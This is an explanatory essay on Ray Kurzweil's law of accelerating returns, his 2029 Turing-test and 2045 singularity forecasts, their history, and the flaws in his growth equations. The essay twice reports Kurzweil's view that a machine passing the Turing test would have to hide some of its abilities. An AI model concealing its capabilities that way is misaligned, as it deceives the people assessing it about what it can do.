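# Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and his forecasts for 2029 and 2045

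## Kurzweil's forecasts and the ideas behind them

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, has forecast that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. He has also forecast a "singularity" around 2045, when people will merge with their machines and change will become too fast for an unaided mind to follow. He bases both dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that technology improves exponentially because people use each generation of tools to build the next.

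Kurzweil made his name in pattern recognition. In 1976 his company introduced a machine that read printed text in any typeface aloud for blind people, according to a chronology from Kurzweil Technologies. He later developed speech synthesizers, music synthesizers and an early commercial system for large-vocabulary speech recognition, and he now works at Google as Principal Researcher and AI Visionary.

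People quote Kurzweil's dates partly because he names a specific year and partly because he has not changed it. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he points out that both in a 1999 book and in 2005 he gave 2029 as the year a machine would pass the Turing test. His reputation also helped. *'Human' machines*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of the 1999 book, told readers to take the predictions very seriously, citing his record of judging what faster chips would make possible.

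People arguing about Kurzweil tend to confuse three questions: whether the law is sound, whether the dates will prove right, and whether a correct date would be evidence for the law. The answers can differ. Engineers could build a machine that passes the Turing test in 2029 using methods that depend little on the steady fall in computer prices. Computers could also keep getting cheaper as Kurzweil expects while the software lags by fifty years.

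### Exponential growth and the logarithmic chart

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same factor over any two periods of equal length. Its growth rate is usually given as a doubling time, T. After t years, a quantity that started at N₀ has grown to N₀ × 2^(t/T).

Suppose that $1,000 buys a million calculations per second today and that this figure doubles every two years. After ten years, or five doublings, the same sum buys 32 million. After twenty years it buys about a billion, and after thirty about 33 billion. If the figure instead rose by one million every two years, it would reach 16 million after thirty years.

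An ordinary chart displays such numbers badly because a scale tall enough for the thirtieth year makes the first twenty look flat. A logarithmic chart spaces its vertical axis by factors, so the distance from 1 to 10 equals the distance from 10 to 100. The line in the example then rises by the same height each decade, which makes it straight, and its slope gives the doubling time. If the doubling time shrinks, the line bends upward. Kurzweil believes he found such a bend in the history of computing.

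In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) uses two examples to explain why people misjudge exponential growth. The first is the old tale of the inventor of chess, who asks his emperor for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Halfway across the board the inventor has about 4 billion grains, the yield of one large field. By the last square the total is 18 million trillion. The second example is the internet, which quadrupled from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years during the 1980s without the public noticing. A decade later it also quadrupled in two years, but from 20 million to 80 million nodes, and everybody noticed.

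If computing power doubles every year and Kurzweil has underestimated the brain's power tenfold, machines need another 3.3 doublings to match it, which delays his date by a little over three years. An error in the doubling time matters far more, because a millionfold gain takes twenty years if power doubles every year and forty if it doubles every two years. A critic who wants to move the dates back by decades therefore has to dispute the doubling time or the assumption that computing power is what limits machines.

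Kurzweil's descriptions of the trend are sometimes inconsistent with his own chart. In 2024 he wrote that the world had entered the "sharply steepening" part of the exponential curve in the early 2020s, one page after printing the price trend as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale. A pure exponential has no such part, because the place where it seems to bend on a linear scale depends on how the axes are drawn. He can fairly claim that each doubling now adds more computing power than all the earlier ones combined, and that a steady trend can look sudden when it crosses a threshold people care about.

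### Moore's law and price-performance

The best-known exponential trend in technology is Moore's law, which concerns transistors, the tiny switches on a computer chip. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noted in the mid-1960s that engineers were doubling the density of transistors on a chip every 12 months. In the mid-1970s he revised the figure to about 24 months, as Kurzweil recounts in *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008).

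Kurzweil prefers another measure, price-performance, which is the number of calculations per second that 1,000 dollars buys after adjusting for inflation. It reflects everything that makes computing cheaper, including better chip design and parallel processing, whereas Moore counted only components. It also applies to machines built before the transistor. Kurzweil's 2001 chart covers 49 machines from across the twentieth century, and the early ones used gears, relays or vacuum tubes.

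The two measures can grow at different rates. In 2001 Kurzweil reasoned that smaller transistors are closer together, so signals travel shorter distances and circuits run faster. Twice as many transistors at twice the speed gives four times the computing power every 24 months, or a doubling every 12 months. In his 2024 book he gives a slower rate of one doubling every 16 months. This is consistent with the gain he reports since 2005 of about 11,200-fold per dollar, which is between 13 and 14 doublings in roughly 18 years.

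Kurzweil needs the broader measure because he never expected Moore's law to last. In 2001, and again in 2008, he wrote that it would end around 2019, when transistors would be a few atoms wide, and that other kinds of hardware would continue the growth in price-performance. He also called processing power necessary but not sufficient for human-level machines. They would need software too, and in 2008 he expected it to come mainly from copying the methods of the human brain.

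### The Turing test

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed his test to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too vague to discuss. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a parlour game in which an interrogator, sitting apart from a man and a woman, tries to tell which is which from their typed answers alone. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part, which produces the version most people now have in mind, with one machine, one human competitor (the "foil") and one judge.

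Because the questions in Turing's test are typed, the interrogator can ask about almost anything without seeing or hearing the respondent. In Turing's sample exchange, the respondent declines to write a sonnet and answers a chess problem and a sum. The sum takes about thirty seconds, and the answer is wrong by a hundred. Whether or not Turing intended the error, it fits the test, since he observes that slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give away a man pretending to be a machine. Kurzweil makes the converse point in 2024, arguing that a program that instantly solved any mathematical problem would fail, so a machine has to hide some of its abilities to pass.

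Turing also forecast that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits (some 125 megabytes) would play the imitation game so well that an "average interrogator" would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questioning. Such a machine would fool ordinary people in at least three out of ten short conversations. This is a much lower standard than being indistinguishable from a person, which would reduce interrogators to guessing and make them right only half the time.

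Turing offered those numbers as a prediction for about the year 2000, not as a pass mark. He never specified how long a proper test should last, how skilled the judges should be, or how many a machine must fool. In *Passing the Turing Test*, a chapter of his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, Kurzweil called Turing "very precisely imprecise" about the rules. He added that the technology for a pass was already close at hand if the judges were naive enough and the test short enough. But he held that Turing expected a pass by 2000 that no reasonable person familiar with the field would question. That reading doesn't fit well with Turing's own wording, since five minutes with an average interrogator is close to the lenient test Kurzweil was warning about.

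The 2029 forecast is imprecise because the Turing test it relies on is loosely defined. Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor tried to remove this looseness by writing detailed rules when they staked 20,000 dollars on whether a computer would pass the test by 2029 (*Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002). Kurzweil describes their rules as much harder to satisfy than other interpretations of the test.

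### Where the word "singularity" comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value, such as where it would require dividing by zero. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to history in *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary of his friend, who was a founder of modern computing. Ulam recalls a conversation about ever faster progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Later writers, including Kurzweil, quote the sentence as von Neumann's own words, but it is Ulam's summary of their conversation, and it concerns technology and ways of life in general. The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of a machine more intelligent than its makers in the 1960s. He argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine better than any person at all such work could design an even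 better machine. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. Kurzweil traces Vinge's use of the word to a 1986 novel, but the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* cites a magazine piece from January 1983, in which Vinge compared this arrival to the centre of a black hole. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that for him "the superhumanity is the essence" of the singularity, and that without it von Neumann's acceleration would only bring more technical riches. Like Kurzweil, he extrapolated largely from the trend in computer hardware, and he said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

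Kurzweil uses "singularity" differently from Vinge, and they disagree about what happens, when, and how much anyone can know beforehand. For Vinge, the singularity begins with superhuman intelligence, and the human era ends shortly afterwards. Kurzweil expects about sixteen years between a machine that passes for human and the singularity, during which people will connect their brains to computers. Vinge also lists such a connection as one of four routes to superhuman intelligence. He thought that existing models of the world would have to be discarded, but Kurzweil maintained in 2001 that people can already say meaningful things about life after the singularity, because civilisation will still be human. Kurzweil also insists that growth stays finite throughout, and that the break exists only for minds that have not sped up along with it.

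### Three events and their dates

Kurzweil gives dates for three events: a machine passing a Turing test, machines reaching human level, and the singularity. He closely links the first two. AI Impacts, a research group that collects forecasts about AI, quotes his 2005 book in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. In the quoted passage, he expects computers to pass the test by the end of the 2020s, and he takes a pass to indicate intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans. The table lists his main forecasts. Some of the earlier ones come from *The Singularity*, a talk for the website Edge (Kurzweil, 2001).

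| Forecast | Target year | Where he made it | Year stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers pass the Turing test beyond reasonable dispute | 2020 to 2070 | *The Age of Intelligent Machines* | 1990 |
| A computer passes the Turing test | by 2029 | *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, as Kurzweil recalls it | 1999 |
| Machine intelligence becomes comparable to human intelligence | within 30 years (about 2031) | Edge talk, Kurzweil | 2001 |
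| Machines overtake all human brains combined in calculations per second | about 2030 | Edge talk, Kurzweil | 2001 |
| Singularity | shortly before 2050 | Edge talk, Kurzweil | 2001 |
| A computer passes the Turing test under agreed rules | by the end of 2029 | the wager, Kapor and Kurzweil | 2002 |
| Computers pass the Turing test | by the end of the 2020s | *The Singularity Is Near*, quoted by AI Impacts | 2005 |
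| Singularity | about 2045 | *The Singularity Is Near*, as Kurzweil restates it | 2005 |
| 1,000 dollars of computing matches one human brain | about 2020 | Scientific American | 2008 |
| The software of intelligence is largely mastered | 2029 | Scientific American | 2008 |
| Machines show the full range of human intellect, emotions and skills | within 25 years (about 2033) | Scientific American | 2008 |
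| 1,000 dollars of computing matches all human brains | 2055 | Scientific American | 2008 |
| People extend their minds many millions of times over | by 2045 | *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil | 2024 |

A Turing test covers only what a person can convey in text, and the result depends on the rules. Human level is a broader and vaguer standard. In 2008 Kurzweil included physical movement, which a typed conversation cannot test, and his wording put that fuller achievement a few years after 2029. A machine could therefore pass a lenient test while falling well short of human level, or reach human level before it can pass a strict test. Kurzweil expects that by the time a machine passes a strict test, it will already surpass the best humans in most fields and will have had to learn to hide this.

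The singularity requires much more than either of the other two forecasts. In the 2024 version, people must connect the upper layers of the brain to computers in the cloud, which would take advances in nanotechnology and medicine that no chatbot could demonstrate. It is also the hardest of the three to check, because "change so rapid that it ruptures history" has no threshold. The part closest to a measurable claim is the millions-fold extension of the mind.

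Inside his 2024 book, Kurzweil describes his 2029 forecast as being about a Turing test, but the cover copy credits him with having predicted "human-level intelligence by 2029". Publishers and journalists often make this substitution. Kurzweil invites it, since he regards a valid pass as proof of human-level language and common sense. But a reader who doubts that a conversation can prove so much could reasonably treat these as two separate forecasts and find one right and the other wrong.

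## 1990 to 1999: how the date narrowed to 2029

In 1990 Kurzweil predicted a fifty-year range for when a machine would pass the Turing test beyond dispute. In 1999 he settled on 2029.

### The window of 1990

Kurzweil (1990), in *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, opens his discussion of the Turing test with two imaginary news stories about a program that has passed it. In one, which he thought would almost certainly never appear, Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, praises the achievement, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a persistent critic of the field, admits he was wrong. In the other, which he expected, Minsky complains that the judge knew too little about AI and had too little time, and Dreyfus calls the report hype and offers himself as the judge.

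Because he expected a long argument and not one decisive day, Kurzweil divided progress into four levels:

- **Level 1:** programs arguably match people in narrow fields, such as playing chess or diagnosing illnesses. He thought computers had already reached this level.
- **Level 2:** nobody seriously doubts that computers match or beat people at a wide range of tasks. He expected this around 2000.
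- **Level 3:** a single system arguably passes the full test, but critics dispute the method. He expected such reports to begin in the first decade of the new century and the controversy to last for at least several decades more.
- **Level 4:** no reasonable person familiar with the field questions that computers can pass. He dated this to between 2020 and 2070.

The book's chronology, which Kurzweil Technologies republished in 1996, gives the same window and adds that passing the test "indicates human-level intelligence". The chapter on the test contains no calculation for either end of the window. Kurzweil observed that Turing, who had allowed fifty years, would be off by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4, and he admitted that his own forecast might be no more accurate.

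Kurzweil later remembered the window as narrower than it was. In *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2014) says he had predicted a pass in the first half of the century, which leaves out the window's last twenty years. He wrote the essay after an event much like his second news story. The University of Reading had announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy with imperfect English, had passed the test in conversations of reportedly five minutes each. Like his imaginary Minsky, Kurzweil objected that the judges were naive and had too little time. He also tried the program himself. When he asked how many marbles he had if each of three boxes held two, it answered "Not too many."

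### The chess forecast

Kurzweil's 1990 forecast about chess did much to make people listen to him in 1999. People usually quote it with the year 1998, as the reviewer for The Christian Science Monitor did, but the chronology in the 1990 book gives 2000 as the year when "the world chess champion is a computer". Kurzweil restated the forecast as "by the end of the decade" in *The virtual book revisited*, a February 1993 column for Library Journal.

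In 1990 the leading chess program, Carnegie Mellon University's HiTech, was rated 2400, and the human champion was rated 2800. Kurzweil later estimated that chess programs gained 45 rating points a year. At that pace, they would close the 400-point gap in just under nine years, in 1999.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so the forecast was slightly late whichever year one uses. Other experts had done worse. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* describes a 1984 panel that could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player.

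By 1990, though, the question had become much easier. Two Carnegie Mellon machines, HiTech and Deep Thought, had beaten two respected grandmasters in 1989, and IBM had begun its own project late that year. Chess, unlike conversation, also has a rating scale, so anyone could see how far behind the machines were and how fast they were gaining.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil treated Kasparov's defeat as a model for other skills. Kasparov had played the best machines of 1990, found them weak, and concluded that none would ever come close to beating him. Kurzweil expected people to make the same mistake about one skill after another, although he granted that many skills are far harder to copy than chess. This is a good reason not to judge a fast-moving field by its current machines, but it doesn't help predict when a computer will hold a convincing conversation.

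### A date for the hardware

Between the two books, Kurzweil's dates began to cluster around 2020. *Machine Intelligence* (Kurzweil, 1991), another of his Library Journal columns, tells the history of AI as if looking back from that year. Researchers at the University of Texas announce TIM, a program that passes a Turing test by voice. AI experts reject the claim because the judge was inexperienced and the conversation too short, but TIM becomes a hit at Disney World. In 2020 an improved TIM convinces Minsky but not Dreyfus. This puts a widely accepted pass at the start of the 1990 window, but the column is partly a comic sketch, so it is hard to know how seriously Kurzweil meant the year.

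Kurzweil was more definite about hardware. In November 1992 he discussed a Ricoh computer that could simulate 128 million neural connections per second. He estimated that it was 150 million times slower than the human brain, and predicted that machines would match the brain's processing power by 2019. In the 1993 column he wrote that he should have said 2020, "so as not to imply such precision in these matters". He was also considering an earlier date, because Toshiba had since introduced a machine that could process two billion connections per second.

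These figures imply that computing power doubles every year, since a 150-million-fold gap is about 27 doublings and 1992 to 2019 is 27 years. In the 1990 chronology, however, computing power per unit of cost had doubled only every 18 to 24 months over the previous forty years. At that pace, the gap would close between 2033 and 2047. The faster assumed doubling therefore makes the hardware date 14 to 28 years earlier, and it probably explains much of why Kurzweil became confident in the early part of his window.

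### Forecasts in the present tense

The last part of the 1999 book has four chapters, titled 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Kurzweil describes each year in the present tense, as a reporter living in it might, under headings such as communication, business, warfare and philosophy. For 2019, he writes without qualification that household robots "are now ubiquitous and reliable".

This makes the forecasts vivid but hard to count. The sentence about robots contains at least three claims: that such machines exist, that most homes have them, and that they work well. If robots were reliable but rare in 2019, one grader might mark the whole sentence wrong and another might give it partial credit. Because the forecasts are in the present tense, they also describe what is true in a particular year without giving the date it became true. A device that everybody bought in 2011 and one that went on sale in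 December 2018 could both fit the 2019 chapter.

The 2019 chapter ends with a fictional conversation between the author and a woman of that year, who talks about her children and her virtual assistant. She recalls an attack in Oklahoma in 2013 in which an engineered flu virus killed 16,000 people. That detail is more precise than most of the book's forecasts, but nobody would sensibly count it as one. A few pages earlier, however, Kurzweil writes outside the fiction that anyone with the knowledge and equipment of a typical graduate student can now create highly destructive disease agents. The story illustrates this forecast, so a grader has to decide which parts are forecast and which are fiction.

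Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) discuss this difficulty in general terms in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They count only falsifiable statements as predictions, meaning those that lead people to expect different things depending on whether they are true. If an author has not written in that form, the reader must extract the testable part without making the claim stronger or weaker than the author intended. The testable part often rules out less than the original statement seemed to. Kurzweil's 1999 book is one of their case studies, and their volunteer assessors later disagreed with his own assessment of its accuracy.

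### The Turing test in 2019 and 2029

In the 2019 chapter, Kurzweil describes "prevalent reports" of computers passing the Turing test, but knowledgeable observers find that these tests fall short on the sophistication of the judge or the length of the interviews. The consensus in his imagined 2019 is that no computer has yet passed a valid test, though "there is growing controversy on this point". This is Level 3 of his 1990 scheme, a pass that critics dispute.

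Kurzweil forecast that there would be no accepted pass of the Turing test by 2019, which was roughly right, but some later lists report the opposite. AGIRecord's *Ray Kurzweil*, an entry in an online record of AI forecasts, lists his prediction for 2019 as "Computers routinely pass the Turing Test" and counts it as a failure because no system did so.

In the book's table of contents, the summary of the 2029 chapter describes a world in which computers have read all available literature and machines "claim to be conscious and these claims are largely accepted", but it does not mention the test. In his 2014 essay, Kurzweil says he first specified 2029 for a pass in the 1999 book. Together with the 2019 chapter, this puts the first valid pass between 2019 and 2029, so "by 2029" states the forecast better than "in 2029".

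The exact year probably comes partly from the book's structure. Kurzweil published it in 1999 and looked ahead ten, twenty and thirty years. A book published in 2001 on the same plan would have had a chapter on 2031, and in his 2001 Edge talk he did say that machine intelligence would become comparable to human intelligence within thirty years.

### What the hardware argument could support

Kurzweil's 1999 figures imply that computers would catch up with the brain around 2020, not 2029. By his account, the doubling time for computer speed had shrunk from three years in the early 1900s to two in the 1950s and 1960s, and to one by the late 1990s. He judged the most advanced computers of the day to be about a million times simpler than the brain, give or take one or two orders of magnitude. A million is about twenty doublings, which would take about twenty years at one doubling a year. An error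 of two orders of magnitude would move the date by nearly seven years.

His figures for what $1,000 would buy fit together less well. In the book, $1,000 buys about a trillion calculations per second in 2009, the capacity of one human brain in 2019 and the capacity of a thousand brains in 2029. The thousandfold gain from 2019 to 2029 is ten doublings, or one a year. But Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at about 20 million billion calculations per second, both in Scientific American and, by implication, in his 1992 comparison with the Ricoh machine. Going from a trillion to that figure takes more than fourteen doublings. At one a year from 2009, a $1,000 machine would match the brain in 2023 rather than 2019.

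A slip of four years matters less than the software, whose arrival can't be predicted from the trend in computing speed. In 1999 Kurzweil thought engineers might obtain the software by scanning a brain and copying its circuits, or by training very large neural networks (computer simulations of neurons) until the machines could read and understand the world's books on their own.

Kurzweil tied 2029 to brain scanning in his interview with The Christian Science Monitor. He said that by then people would be able to scan someone's brain, record every detail relevant to how it processes information, and re-create those processes in a computer. He expected this to be routine by 2040. The roughly nine years between brain-level hardware and 2029 were therefore time he allowed for software, based on his judgement of how quickly scanning would improve. He still allowed the same time in 2008.

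### How people received the date

Early press coverage was friendly but did not dwell on a Turing test in 2029. Slashdot's *Review: The Age of Spiritual Machines*, from January 1999, says Kurzweil forecast computers as smart as people by 2020, which was his date for the hardware rather than for intelligence. The publisher encouraged this reading by promising on the book's jacket that machines would exceed the brain's memory and computing ability by 2020, "with human attributes not far behind".

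The Slashdot reviewer thought the book deserved attention because Kurzweil had been right about chess and the growth of the internet. The Monitor's reviewer made a similar argument, focused on brain scanning and machines that would claim to be conscious, and never mentioned the Turing test. A press profile, *Kurzweil's law* (2001), says the best-seller "recharged the long-languishing debate" over machine intelligence.

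AI researchers seem to have been much more sceptical, although the evidence comes from Kurzweil himself. In 2014 he recalled a conference at Stanford University, held after the book came out, where the consensus of AI experts was that a pass would take hundreds of years, if it ever happened. He was writing some fifteen years later and misstated his own 1990 window in the same paragraph, so his figure for the experts is best treated as approximate.

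He also recalled a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, held for the fiftieth anniversary of the meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name. Instant polling there showed a consensus among the experts of 25 to 50 years, or 2031 to 2056. If his memory of both meetings is right, expert opinion moved much closer to his date within a few years. By 2014 he believed 2029 had become the median view, and he was pleased that a growing number of people thought him too conservative.

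## 2001: the law of accelerating returns and its mathematical model

In January 2001 Kurzweil published *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, a long essay that sets out the reasoning behind his dates. He states the law in words, plots a century of computing machines, derives equations for the trend and fits a curve to it. The equations contain an error that he corrected in 2005. Even the corrected equations match his curve only if spending on computers grew implausibly slowly during the twentieth century.

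### The law in words

Kurzweil argues that an evolutionary process speeds up through feedback, because each stage uses the methods that came out of the one before. His example in biology is DNA, which gave evolution a way of recording its results. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, but by the Cambrian explosion major changes took only tens of millions. His example in technology is computer design. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil (2004) recalls that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, while their successors used computers to work out many details of the next machine.

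Kurzweil calls what accumulates "order", meaning how well information fits a purpose. In 2004 he distinguished order from the quantity and complexity of information. Doubling the size of a file of radiation readings adds data but no order, while replacing several complicated theories with one simple theory adds order and reduces complexity. For living things the purpose is survival, and for a program that picks shares it is making money. The definition works for one purpose at a time, but he gives no unit for comparing the order in a bacterium with the order in a microchip. In practice he relies on the measurable "returns" of a process, such as its speed or cost-effectiveness.

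In a second feedback, people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, and Kurzweil concludes that the growth rate itself then grows exponentially. Chips, for example, get better every year for the same price, and manufacturers also make more of them.

The last part of the law concerns paradigms, Kurzweil's word for particular technical methods. Each one follows an S-curve, in which growth is slow, then fast, then levels off as the method nears its limit. Pressure then builds for a replacement, and investors fund research into one. By 2004 he had added that the replacement is usually already in use in some niche. For example, around 1960, when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes and still keep a vacuum inside them, transistors already had a strong market in portable radios.

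A chain of S-curves can add up to an exponential. Suppose each paradigm multiplies price-performance by a thousand over twenty years and then stalls. If a successor takes over on time, price-performance rises three powers of ten every twenty years, and its line on a logarithmic chart is roughly straight overall even though each segment bends. If successors arrive every forty years instead, the slope halves, and if none arrives, growth stops. An S-curve does not guarantee a successor, so this part of the law rests on the historical record. Kurzweil counted four such transitions in the history of computing by 2001.

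### The resources for growth

Critics of exponential forecasts often cite animals in a new habitat, such as the rabbits in Australia that multiplied exponentially until they ran short of food and space. Kurzweil replies that an evolutionary process draws on two resources that are "relatively unbounded". One is its own growing order, because each stage supplies better tools for the next. The other is the "chaos" of its surroundings, which supplies new options through mutations in biology and through human ingenuity and changing markets in technology. By 2008, he was calling these resources "essentially without limit" in Scientific American. He accepts that matter and energy can support only a limited amount of computation, but he expects this limit to become relevant only in a couple of centuries.

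Both of Kurzweil's resources are sources of ideas, but making computers also takes money, factories, electricity and engineers, which are limited, like the rabbits' food. Spending on computers cannot outgrow the economy for ever, because it would eventually take up the whole economy. Kurzweil expected the economy to speed up too, and wrote in the 2001 essay that its growth rate would continue to double about every decade. If it started from the 3.5 per cent a year that he says policymakers considered safe, growth would reach 28 per cent a year by about 2030.

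Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, also separates ideas from materials. He notes that growth that depends on material resources must eventually slow, even for a civilisation that spreads through space, because the volume it can reach grows only as the cube of time. He thinks it less obvious that knowledge has an upper limit. For forecasts that end in 2045, though, research and construction budgets matter much more than the volume of space within reach.

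### Five paradigms and 49 machines

Kurzweil's main evidence is his price-performance chart of 49 machines. He sorts them into five paradigms and gives an example of each:

1. **Electromechanical calculators**, such as those that processed the 1890 United States census.
2. **Relays**, which codebreakers used in the Second World War.
3. **Vacuum tubes**, as in the computer with which the broadcaster CBS predicted Eisenhower's election.
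4. **Transistors**, in the machines used for the first space launches.
5. **Integrated circuits**, including the personal computer on which he dictated the essay.

Kurzweil expected the sixth paradigm to be three-dimensional circuits. Chips were still flat, while the brain makes up for its slow connections by packing a hundred trillion of them into three dimensions and running them all at once. He favoured circuits made of carbon nanotubes and claimed that a cubic inch of this circuitry would be a million times more powerful than a brain.

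The line through the machines bends upward because speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. That makes about 13 doublings in the first period, a gain of roughly ten-thousandfold, and eight in the second.

Kurzweil uses the older machines to challenge a common explanation of Moore's law. Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, thought the law might be only a set of goals that the chip industry had agreed to meet. The makers of census calculators and relay machines had no such goals, so if the trend goes back that far, it needs a different explanation. Critics later questioned how Kurzweil had drawn the curve.

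### The model with constant spending

Kurzweil's model has two quantities that change over time, t. V is computing speed per unit of cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. He makes two assumptions about them:

- V = C₁ × W. Computing power is proportional to knowledge.
- dW/dt = C₂ × V. New knowledge arrives at a rate proportional to computing power. (In 2001 he wrote this as an integral, with W as the accumulated total of C₂ × V.)

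Putting the first equation into the second gives

dW/dt = C₁C₂ × W,

which means that knowledge grows in proportion to how much knowledge there already is, like money earning compound interest. The solution is

W = W₀ × e^(C₁C₂t),

where W₀ is the knowledge at the start and e is about 2.718. V grows in the same way, and both double every 0.693/(C₁C₂) years. If C₁C₂ is 0.35 per year, the doubling time is about two years. The starting value matters because, without any knowledge to begin with, the equation never produces any. Kurzweil left it out of the integral in 2001 and put it into his later version.

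Kurzweil's equations have no term for people. Computing power is the only source of new knowledge in them, which is an odd assumption for 1900, when, by his formula, $1,000 bought about one calculation every 28 hours.

Two years earlier, the roboticist Hans Moravec had worked with the same two quantities in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). In one of his cases, a fixed number of people add to W at a steady pace without help from computers, and each addition multiplies speed by the same factor, so speed grows exponentially. A steady exponential trend in computing therefore doesn't prove that computers are speeding up their own development, because engineers working at a constant pace could produce the same trend. Kurzweil needs the upward bend to tell the two explanations apart.

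### Growing budgets and the double exponential

To explain the bend, Kurzweil adds spending on computation, N, and assumes that it also grows exponentially, so that N = N₀ × e^(gt). New knowledge now depends on how much computing people buy as well as on how cheap it is:

dW/dt = C₂ × N × V = C₁C₂N₀ × e^(gt) × W.

The percentage growth rate of knowledge is therefore C₁C₂N, which rises along with spending. The solution is

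W = W₀ × exp[(C₁C₂N₀/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)],

where exp[x] means e to the power x. This is a double exponential, because the exponent itself grows exponentially. The doubling time keeps shrinking, but W never becomes infinite.

The formula that Kurzweil printed in 2001 is different. After simplifying his constants, he wrote

V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t)

and called it a double exponential. Raising a power to another power multiplies the exponents, so this is the same as Ca × Cb^(Cc × Cd × t²). The exponent grows as the square of time, which is far slower. Taking 2 as the base, 2^(t²) reaches about 10^30 when t is 10, while the double exponential 2^(2^t) reaches about 10^308. His printed formula would be right if spending rose by the same amount every year instead of by the same percentage.

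Sandberg's survey repeats the mistake, giving the solution as exp(Ct²) and calling it double exponential. Kurzweil had already fixed it in "The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited", the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In the book's acknowledgements, he thanks Paul Linsay for reviewing the mathematics and lists Moravec among his expert readers. The mistake did not affect Kurzweil's dates, because he took them from a separate curve that is double exponential.

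A more serious problem is that the model and the fitted curve together imply that spending on computation grew slowly. In the model, the growth rate of price-performance is proportional to N, the spending on computation. That growth rate rises 3.4-fold in a century in Kurzweil's fitted curve, so spending should have risen by the same factor, or about 1.2 per cent a year. In 2005 he put this spending at about a trillion dollars a year. Working backwards at 1.2 per cent gives more than 250 billion dollars for 1900, when the computing industry consisted largely of mechanical calculators.

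Actual spending must have grown far faster than that. Perhaps each extra dollar bought much less new knowledge than the one before, or something other than spending caused the acceleration. The model may explain why growth would speed up, but not by how much, which Kurzweil gets from a curve fitted to old machines.

Sandberg also asks why spending should grow independently of knowledge, when more knowledge ought to make people richer and more willing to invest. Kurzweil includes this link in his verbal statement of the law, where resources flow to a technology because it has become more effective. But if spending is proportional to knowledge, dW/dt becomes proportional to W², and W reaches infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil's model avoids this result by leaving out part of the feedback he describes.

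### Why the growth stays finite

Kurzweil calls the assumption that V is proportional to W conservative, because innovations usually multiply one another's effects. For example, a better circuit and a better processor design that each double the speed will together quadruple it. Moravec tried the multiplying version, V = e^W, with computers producing all the new knowledge, and found that growth became infinite in a finite time. He then decided that this was too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching a larger store of knowledge takes more computation. Weaker versions, including V = W², still became infinite. Growth became an ordinary exponential only when he set V equal to W.

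Four years later, Moravec's *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) showed how narrow the boundary is between exponential growth and growth that becomes infinite in finite time. The paper sets the growth rate of x equal to x raised to some power. Starting from x = 1, x becomes infinite at t = 1 with a power of 2, at t = 10 with 1.1, and at t = 100 with 1.01. A power of exactly 1 gives exponential growth, and any power below 1 gives growth slower than any exponential. With a power of one half, for example, x grows only as the square of time.

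Some scholars of science have proposed even slower growth. Sandberg cites Rescher's law, under which the number of first-rate scientific findings rises with the logarithm of total investment. If so, research budgets would have to grow exponentially to produce first-rate findings at a steady rate.

Kurzweil rejects infinite growth because matter and energy seem to be finite. In an exchange with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes, he said it was hard to justify a power greater than 1 on theoretical grounds. His 2005 appendix offers another route to the double exponential, based on networks. If the internet doubles in size, he reasons, it becomes more valuable to each user, but not twice as valuable. He takes its value to each user to be proportional to the logarithm of the number of users, n, which makes its total value proportional to n × log n. A similar term in the growth equation gives

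dW/dt = W + W × ln W,

and W then grows as a double exponential without any increase in spending.

Kurzweil has two mechanisms that lead to the same kind of curve, and he supports his choice partly by saying that the historical trend looks like a double exponential. That is a sensible way to choose a model, but the model then adds little evidence of its own. If the trend straightened out, he could change one assumption and fit that too.

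### The fitted curve and its milestones

The formula Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century machines is

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

In 1900 the exponent is 6 − 11, or −5. In 2000 it is 6 × 3.4 − 11, or 9.4, which gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second. The formula matches his description of the early data well, with an average doubling time of 2.8 years from 1910 to 1950 and two years from 1950 to 1966. The doubling time in 2000 is about 14 months, a little longer than the one year he quotes. It falls to 11 months in 2023 and 8 months in 2049.

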